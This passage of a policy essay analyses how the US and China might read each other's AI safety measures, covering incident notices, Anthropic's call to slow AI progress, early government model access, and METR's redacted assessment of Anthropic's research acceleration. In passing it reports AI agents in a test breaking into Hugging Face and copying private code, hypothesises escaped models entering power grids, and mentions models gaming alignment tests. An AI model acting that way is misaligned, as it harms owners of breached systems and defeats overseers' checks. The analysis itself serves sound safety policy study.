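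Even a bare notice reveals something about the sender's AI capabilities. If Washington warned Beijing that an escaped model had entered three electricity networks, Beijing would learn that the model was able to do it, whatever else was redacted. The list of affected systems should at least be limited to the recipient's own, or it would also show the recipient weak targets elsewhere. Frequent notices would also give a rival some idea of how much testing the sender does. Still, these fields reveal far less about training, unreleased models and the size of a lead than OpenAI's public report did.

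### Telling an accident from an attack

The notice cannot prove that the incident was an accident. A spy agency that got caught could send the same notice, call the incident unintended and blame a runaway test. That excuse has become more plausible since OpenAI and Anthropic showed that such accidents happen.

Timing would help to distinguish an accident from spying. A spy wants to stay hidden, so a notice that arrives before the victim detects the intrusion is good evidence of an accident. OpenAI could not have sent such a notice, because Hugging Face detected the break-in first. The recipient can also check the notice against later events. If the sender reports that it stopped the model at noon and the intrusion continues into the evening, the sender has either lied or lost control.

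What the intruder took also matters. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for help with their test tasks, which a spy would have had little reason to steal, but they also copied private code. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Beijing would probably have been less generous if an American company's agents had copied code from a Chinese company. To persuade Beijing that it meant no harm, OpenAI might have had to let outside evaluators examine its records or explain what the test was for, which a minimal notice would leave out.

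Elmgren and Koh would exclude incidents that are clearly adversarial and have been attributed to a state, which would help keep the channel from becoming another place to trade accusations. But a notice would be most useful in the first hours, when the recipient may not yet know whether an incident is adversarial. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, either country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

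The most dangerous confusion would involve the armed forces. A 2024 article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea while the US military tries to tell China's that the system's actions are unintended. A civilian agency that works with AI companies might know nothing about that system. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two militaries separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Unless the two arrangements are connected, a warning about a military AI accident could reach officials who have no authority to order their forces to hold fire.

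## When safety measures look like a bid for advantage

A government judges a rival's intentions partly by the safety measures the rival proposes or adopts. A country that asks everyone to slow down while it is ahead, lets its spy agency test new models early, or invites a competitor to explain its own accidents may be acting out of caution or trying to stay ahead. A rival that suspects the second motive, even wrongly, may not be reassured.

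### An appeal to slow down and stay ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

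In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thought an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

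The essay also treats a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" to the United States and the world (quoted at length in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. If those projects avoid the risks, he expects they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this reasoning, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

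To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He predicted that these steps could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) highlighted.

The essay's arguments for caution and for chip controls fit together better than its critics allow. Suppose that American companies are nine months ahead. If they spend nine extra months on safety while China carries on, they lose their lead. If chip controls set China back by another nine months, the Americans can spend that time on safety and still be nine months ahead. Amodei thinks China would be both less careful and more dangerous with the strongest AI, so he sees the controls as a way to make time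 for caution. But an official in Beijing cannot know whether the Americans would spend the extra months on safety or keep them as a longer lead. Amodei himself says pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never says which advantage would matter, or how large and lasting it would have to be. A country with a better model still needs minerals and factories to build drones, and trained units to use them. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as an obedient tool whenever the subject is China. That seems unfair, because the quoted passage considers a Chinese loss of control before it considers Chinese domination. It is harder to answer Bauschard's warning that Chinese leaders, facing a very large American lead, might act against Taiwan or American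 AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

### How Beijing took it

On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

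Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. An American who calls for restraint has to answer that charge. A promise to stay ahead of China is an obvious answer, but it is also what Beijing objects to most.

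Chinese suspicion of safety proposals predated the essay. The state-linked account Yuyuantantian had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, traces the worry to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and thinks Chinese officials fear the US could use AI safety the same way. In July Xi had said that AI must always remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

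Anthropic's record gave rivals more reason to suspect a bid for advantage. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said the Biden administration had not done enough to extend America's lead, and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic said the main task for America and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage.

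Some Chinese experts saw a commercial motive. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. A company that governments regard as "strategic infrastructure" gains political importance and a higher valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models, although Xiao has argued for safety work with Americans in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. There are similar doubts in the West. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

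Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese analysts often underestimate how sincerely Americans hold such views. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese contact that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies should lead in so powerful a technology. The contact found it hard to believe that this was his only reason. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic holds its beliefs about China with a kind of religious certainty.

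Proof that an executive is sincere might not help, because one who exaggerates a danger for profit may stop when it is no longer profitable, while one who truly believes that China must not lead will keep asking for export controls. According to Zhang, Chinese engineers used to think that they and their American counterparts shared ideals and business sense, and are growing angry as they discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. In a post that spread widely in September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. Any technical exchange on safety would need the help of researchers like him.

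### Early access for the government

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order's purpose as finding and repairing software flaws through a partnership between the government, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators.

Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

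This makes sense as a safety measure. If a new model can find hundreds of flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, defenders need time to fix them before criminals get a similar tool. Someone also has to check how dangerous the model is, and a government knows things about foreign hackers and weaknesses in its own systems that a company does not.

A rival could read the order as a plan for early use, though no Chinese official is known to have said so. The following is an analysis of what an official might conclude.

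The tests identify the models that are best at hacking, which are also the most useful to an attacker. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the agencies carrying out the order include the National Security Agency, which both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When the NSA finds a flaw in a program used in both the United States and China, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. With a month's head start, it could report some flaws and keep others, and nobody in Beijing would see which ones it had kept. By helping to choose trusted partners, the government would also influence whose systems get protection first.

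Other news from that month would have made this reading more plausible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models.

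There are reasons to doubt that the order was a cover for any of this. The NSA was testing Claude Mythos in May, before the order existed, so it did not need a new framework to get a powerful model. Developers can refuse to take part. The order also makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property, use and disclosure, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Those terms may reassure an American company, which can complain if officials break them, but a foreign government cannot check whether officials follow them.

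Washington would gain little by abandoning the tests. It would look careless for letting companies release such models unexamined, and Beijing would have more reason to fear a catastrophe. Washington could reduce Beijing's suspicion by having a civilian body such as the standards agency NIST do the testing, and by keeping the models from the NSA's hackers until release. But it would give up some of the country's best expertise in judging a cyber weapon, and Beijing would still have to take Washington's word that the NSA had no early access.

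### Talks as a source of intelligence

Two months after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, former American officials argued for the talks at an Asia Society event in San Francisco. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said Americans could use talks to see where China was going with AI, how it was getting there and where it had succeeded or failed. Chow reported that she then asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

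Chu's case suits an American audience because it does not require trusting China. The 2024 Geneva meeting produced little, and a sceptic in Congress could fairly ask why a second attempt would go better. But if the talks yield useful intelligence, they are worth holding even if China breaks every promise it makes.

Chinese officials can read the same remarks. Safety talks have to deal with failures, and to learn from one, delegates must ask which test missed the problem, how long the model ran before anyone noticed and whether the same weakness remains. An intelligence officer would ask much the same questions. A Chinese engineer who answered honestly could help prevent an accident in either country, but might also show the Americans where to attack.

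Beijing can protect its technical secrets by sending people who know few of them. The political and foreign-policy officials it sent to Geneva could not have revealed many, although there is no evidence that Beijing chose them for that reason. If Beijing becomes more guarded, the Americans will also get less of the intelligence that Chu promised them.

The damage from one speech is probably small, because Chu had left government and Chinese officials presumably already knew that diplomats report what they hear. Thorbecke makes a similar case for talks in terms that both capitals could accept, arguing that each side should be able to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, warns that leaders without this knowledge will assume the other side is sacrificing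 safety to win. Chu and Thorbecke want Washington to learn more about Chinese AI, but only Chu talks about exploiting what it learns.

### The distillation dispute

American officials also have reason to wonder why China wants to talk. Twelve days before the first session of the new dialogue, US security agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation. According to ABC News, China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique. Developers do often train a small model on the answers of their own larger one, but the Americans object to Chinese companies doing this with American models without permission.

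An official in Washington who believes the accusation of theft may suspect that Chinese scientists who ask how Anthropic tests Claude want to build a better copy. The official may also sincerely worry about safety, because a company can copy a model's skills without copying its safeguards. Since both complaints concern the same conduct, Beijing can easily dismiss the one about carelessness as a polite version of the one about theft.

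American companies' measures against distillation do little to answer Beijing's complaint that the United States wants a monopoly. To prevent distillation, a company has to check who its customers are, limit their queries and close suspicious accounts. It would do the same to stop criminals from misusing a model, so a Chinese developer who loses access cannot easily tell whether the company was trying to prevent distillation or criminal misuse.

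The quarrel also makes it harder for either country to examine the other's models. Thorough safety tests and distillation can both require many thousands of answers from a model. If Anthropic let a Chinese institute test Claude, it would have to trust the institute not to pass the answers to a Chinese developer. If it refused, Beijing could accuse it of hiding something.

### What would make restraint believable

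People who want safety and people who want dominance sometimes propose the same thing, so a rival learns more from proposals that the second group would avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think an American proposal is equally likely to come from either motive. They expect someone who wants safety to propose a slowdown with export controls 60% of the time, and someone who wants dominance to do so 50% of the time. Hearing that proposal raises their belief in the safety motive only to about 55%. If they expect 30% of the first group and 5% of the second to offer to give up part of the American lead, that offer would raise their belief to about 86%. It is stronger evidence because giving up part of a lead works against dominance. The example is simplified, since many people have both motives.

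To reassure a rival, a safety measure has to involve a sacrifice that a government seeking dominance would not want to make. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. That may show conviction, but it could hardly reassure Beijing, because the aim was to keep AI from the Chinese military and intelligence services. In November 2026, Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at times sacrificed large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But if Anthropic slows down and OpenAI overtakes it, the United States may be as far ahead of China as before.

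A rival can also check whether a safety rule binds the country proposing it, because such a rule is harder to mistake for containment. According to Deccan Chronicle, the account Yuyuantantian said on August 30 that before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. American officials could make the same demand of Beijing. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. A common disclosure rule would therefore require real changes in China, and Beijing could show that it was serious about the account's demand by applying the rule to its own companies first.

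Some of the measures in dispute do better on these tests than others.

| Measure | What it costs the proposer | Does it bind both countries? | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Privacy and staff time | No | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| US controls on chip exports | Lost sales | No, they target China | Nothing |
| US government access before release | Up to a month's delay for the company, while the state gains early use | No | Safer software, if manufacturers repair the flaws |
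| Common disclosure and audit rules | New duties for its own developers | Yes | The same information it provides |
| An equal delay before each major release | Time | Yes | The rival's delay |

Even if both countries waited three months before each release, the leader would stay ahead, and the other country might suspect that the delay was meant to keep it behind. The leader could respond by waiting longer than its rival, but it would then give up some of its lead. Amodei accepts that only up to a limit, and Trump rejects it.

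The remaining test is reciprocity, meaning that each side gives something comparable to what it asks for. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. One answer, from MacCarthy and Schonander, is to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Amodei's November essay also supports coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

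That may be the only arrangement Washington would accept, and it would stop either side from trading safety for chips. But it leaves China's main grievance unaddressed, so the exchange would have to be fair on the narrow subject it does cover. Each delegation could agree to answer any question it asks the other. Chu's question about China's failures would then seem less like spying, because the Americans would have to discuss their own failures too.

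## When secrecy looks like recklessness

A developer that wants to protect its lead can choose to publish nothing about its models. Its rivals then get no scores, training methods or hints of what is coming next. But they will wonder why it is hiding its work, and those who already fear a catastrophe may suspect that its safety record is poor.

As in the earlier example, the rival government sees a 50% chance that a foreign developer is careful and a 30% chance that it has a strong lead, but this time the developer publishes nothing. The second column below gives invented figures for how often the rival would expect each kind of developer to stay silent.

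| Kind of developer | Chance of silence | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and careful | 60% | 15% | 19.1% |
| Strong and careless | 90% | 15% | 28.7% |
| Modest and careful | 20% | 35% | 14.9% |
| Modest and careless | 50% | 35% | 37.2% |

The rival's belief that the developer is careless rises from 50% to about 66%, and its belief that the developer has a strong lead rises from 30% to about 48%. The probability it gives to the most frightening combination, a careless developer with a strong lead, almost doubles.

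In the earlier example, silence made the developer look weaker because strong developers had the most to show, but here they have the most to hide. Silence deepens the rival's fear of dominance if strong developers hide more often than modest ones, and its fear of catastrophe if careless developers hide more often than careful ones. Both conditions hold with these figures, and developers that are both strong and careless are the most likely to hide. Under the same assumptions, publishing would itself ease both fears. The rival would become more confident that the developer is careful (about 64%) and less confident that it has a lead (about 14%), although high scores in the report could push the second figure back up.

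Which set of numbers applies depends on what the rival thinks is normal. A missing system card is conspicuous at a company that sells AI to the public, since such a company usually wants to advertise it, but nobody expects a weapons laboratory to publish one. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published no recent safety results. Washington could conclude that those five hadn't run the tests, disliked the results, or work in a market where few customers ask for them.

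A rival can also get the figures wrong. If it assumes that only careless developers are secretive, it will take a careful developer's secrecy as evidence of carelessness.

### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let inspectors verify this. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had no weapons to hide but feared that the United States, which was trying to organise the overthrow of Saddam Hussein from within, would exploit what the inspectors learned. An inspection team can include spies who recruit informants, help to plan a coup or pick out targets for bombing. Iraq had some grounds for this fear, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover in the UN teams.

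Many foreign governments took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as a sign that it still had weapons. Iraq never allowed enough access to settle the question, so the inspections could not reassure these governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. After the invasion, American investigators found none of the weapons stockpiles they had expected.

Suppose a government put the chance that Iraq was still armed at 50%, and expected an armed Iraq to obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If it expected a disarmed Iraq to obstruct them only 20% of the time, seeing obstruction would raise its estimate to 82%. But a disarmed regime that feared a coup might obstruct inspectors 80% of the time, in which case the estimate should rise only to 53%. The governments that misjudged Iraq were right that it obstructed inspectors, but they underestimated how often a disarmed regime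 would do the same.

Other accounts dispute Iraq's motive. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. On that account Iraq was hiding a weakness, as Britain did between the world wars, but it was hiding it from a third country, Iran. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that the regime was not bluffing. Its leaders could not tell whether admitting to past cheating would bring relief or punishment, and they struggled to get their own officials to cooperate.

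Coe and Vaynman's explanation also fits the later years better than the earlier ones, because Iraq concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995 and the inspectors were at first right to be suspicious. That concealment made all of Iraq's later refusals look worse. An AI developer that has once hidden an accident would face the same suspicion at its next refusal, even if it had a good reason.

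### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic let outsiders see much more than Iraq did, but still left many questions open. In August 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The answer bears on both fears, because AI that helps build its successor could improve faster than anyone can learn to control it, and could also give its owner a growing lead.

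METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

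The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. The access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out.

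METR published its conclusions on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
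| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. At 1.9 times the old rate, the company had made almost two years' worth of progress in one. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are, and METR thought most of the alternatives in the third row fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure in the last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a stretch before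 late 2025, which would make what followed look faster.

METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come just from Anthropic starting to increase its training compute faster. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain. In April Anthropic had credited human researchers with the gains it could identify, so AI's share may have grown quickly.

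Employees disagreed about the cause. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Engineers who write code faster still have to wait for training runs to finish.

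METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic left in the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It had seen but could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research down.

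Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

If Anthropic could have removed the evidence without any description of the gaps, readers would not have known that METR's case was stronger than the published one, or that most of the missing evidence concerned the company's research and its speed. Competitors care about those subjects, so Anthropic has an obvious reason for secrecy that has nothing to do with carelessness.

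An earlier project weakly supports this reading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from any exceptions the report noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This may be because monitoring is safer to discuss than the causes of faster research, which are hard to explain without showing others how to speed up their own.

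Another omission looks worse, because it concerns safety spending directly. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. A suspicious reader will assume that the safety share was embarrassingly small. That may be true, but the split would also help a competitor work out how much computing power Anthropic devotes to its next model, and readers can't tell from the decision alone which explanation is right.

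Readers also have to decide how far to trust METR. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A competent evaluator should disclose both facts, but doing so will not help persuade someone who already thinks American companies and their evaluators are on the same side.

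### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's visit also exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In August the company published a risk report saying that AI had significantly sped up its research, though it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR had read a private version, whose central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

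The public statement was accurate, and Anthropic had a genuine reason to favor a low estimate, but readers came away with a firmer answer than its staff had. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

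Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had welcomed the August document as a moderately positive sign because it disclosed alarming things that Anthropic could have withheld. His praise was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which nobody can check from the published text alone. A small omission like the one about the factor of two does little direct harm, but it gives sceptics an example to cite the next time Anthropic asks for trust.

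Thin evidence can also make a safe model look more dangerous than it is. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the report failed to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because there was no public sign that the model was automating an important field. A foreign ministry would have had the report and the public record, but not the unpublished material that Anthropic gave METR.

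### Whether to publish the evidence

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

There is a safety argument for the redactions as well as a commercial one. Amodei had asked in September for the whole industry to slow down, and publishing methods for faster research would work against that. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. A company that could not protect its methods might refuse to let evaluators in, and then nobody outside would have learned about the acceleration from someone who had seen the data. But Anthropic would want the same redactions if it cared only about staying ahead of OpenAI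 and its Chinese competitors, so they are not evidence of which motive is stronger.

Ajeya Cotra makes the fullest argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written about six weeks before the assessment appeared. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument begins with the problem that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore argues that the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should publish as much of theirs as they can.

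Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. They rarely can now, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share such detail privately, and public documents leave it out. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from speed, so they might weigh risk against speed differently. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

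Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. For example, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published an account of its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret its evidence that well.

Cotra's first benefit, that competitors would learn enough to copy Anthropic's work, is close to what Anthropic fears. The two positions are compatible when the work is something like monitoring, because copying it makes everyone safer. They conflict over a measurement like algorithmic progress, which is good evidence of danger but also useful to anyone who wants to go faster. Cotra's argument is strong enough that the company should have to explain each cut, but it does not settle what to do when the best evidence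 of a risk would also help someone create it.

For a rival state, the third benefit matters most. American readers may trust METR because they know its record and its staff. An official in Beijing knows much less about METR and would need to see the evidence to judge whether it was competent and honest. But any evidence Anthropic published for that official would also be available to every Chinese laboratory.

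### What a company's redactions can say about states

The suspicion in this case is domestic and commercial. Anthropic invited METR in, both work under American law, and both want to avoid a catastrophe. Yet experts who spent eleven weeks with the company had to ask the public to take much of their case on trust. This is good evidence that secrecy can block reassurance even when the two sides are not hostile. A hostile government would probably be harder to satisfy.

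The case is weaker evidence of how a government would react. An American who distrusts Anthropic has remedies that don't harm it. Mowshowitz, for instance, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which could give lawmakers the full assessment. China's legislature can't do that, so Beijing can only spy, ask Washington, or assume the worst and speed up its own work. But a government with good spies may know more than the public and find the redactions less alarming.

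Most officials would also see only a summary. AP (2026) summarized the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader in Beijing could learn from that, and from Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts, that an American company was accelerating and knew things that would help others accelerate. The reader would learn much less about whether Anthropic could control the result. The published version could therefore deepen the fear of dominance while leaving the fear of catastrophe roughly unchanged or making it worse.

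### Official silence about testing

The US government has been less open about its own tests than Anthropic was about METR's. In early November 2026, The Information reported that officials would not release information about the AI testing framework set up under the president's June order (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The plan always included some secrecy, because the tests are classified and their questions might reveal weaknesses in American networks. But a government could describe the procedure without publishing the tests, including which agency is in charge, how many models it has examined and what happens when one does badly. Bucknall and colleagues consider procedural matters like these the safest for rivals to discuss.

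Without those facts, Beijing could draw any of three conclusions. The tests may be working well. They may hardly exist yet, in which case companies are releasing powerful models that no official has properly examined. Or the National Security Agency may be using its early access to prepare attacks. The second possibility adds to the fear of catastrophe and the third to the fear of dominance, so an official who finds both plausible may have both fears.

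Within days of the refusal, Bessent gave his speech about exchanging testing practices with China. The two positions are compatible, because governments often tell each other things they will not tell the public. A confidential briefing might reassure Chinese officials more than a press release would, because they could ask questions. But Chinese researchers and companies left out of the briefing would learn nothing from it, and neither would American experts who might have spotted a flaw in the procedure.

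### Deterring a project that nobody can see

A government that cannot persuade a rival to hold back may threaten, for example, to impose sanctions or sabotage a data centre if the rival lets AI take over building better AI. For the threat to work, the government must be able to tell when the rival has done this, and the rival must believe that it will be left alone if it does not.

Secrecy undermines both conditions. A company may use its most capable models internally for months before the public hears of them, and some are never released. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, and that the steady acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. Satellites can locate data centres but can't detect which models are inside them.

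Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that the rival has exceeded the limit. Spies and satellites raise an alarm 60% of the time if it has, and 15% of the time if it hasn't. Only about 31% of alarms would be genuine, so a government that acted on every one would usually punish a rival that had kept within the limit.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. Crossing the line raises the rival's chance of punishment by 45 percentage points, from 15% to 60%, so the punishment must be more than 2.2 times as large as its gain from crossing. If better observation raised the detection rate to 90% and cut false alarms to 2%, a punishment of about 1.14 times the gain would be enough, and 83% of alarms would be genuine.

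In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can miss an attempt to arm but never detects one that did not happen. This simplification helps isolate the trade-off between transparency and security, but it also rules out the error the United States made over Iraq.

Even a spy inside an AI company might not be able to tell whether it had crossed a line that a rival had set. Suppose the line were a doubling of the pace of progress. METR had internal data, interviews and eleven weeks, and still would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from well below the line to well above it. Anthropic's own staff could not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. A rival government would have to make the same judgment with far less information before deciding whether to attack a data centre.

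## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

More information about a rival would prevent some of those mistakes, but a developer that learns a competitor is just behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. Researchers have built several formal models of such races, which give conflicting results on whether openness helps.

### When the strongest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

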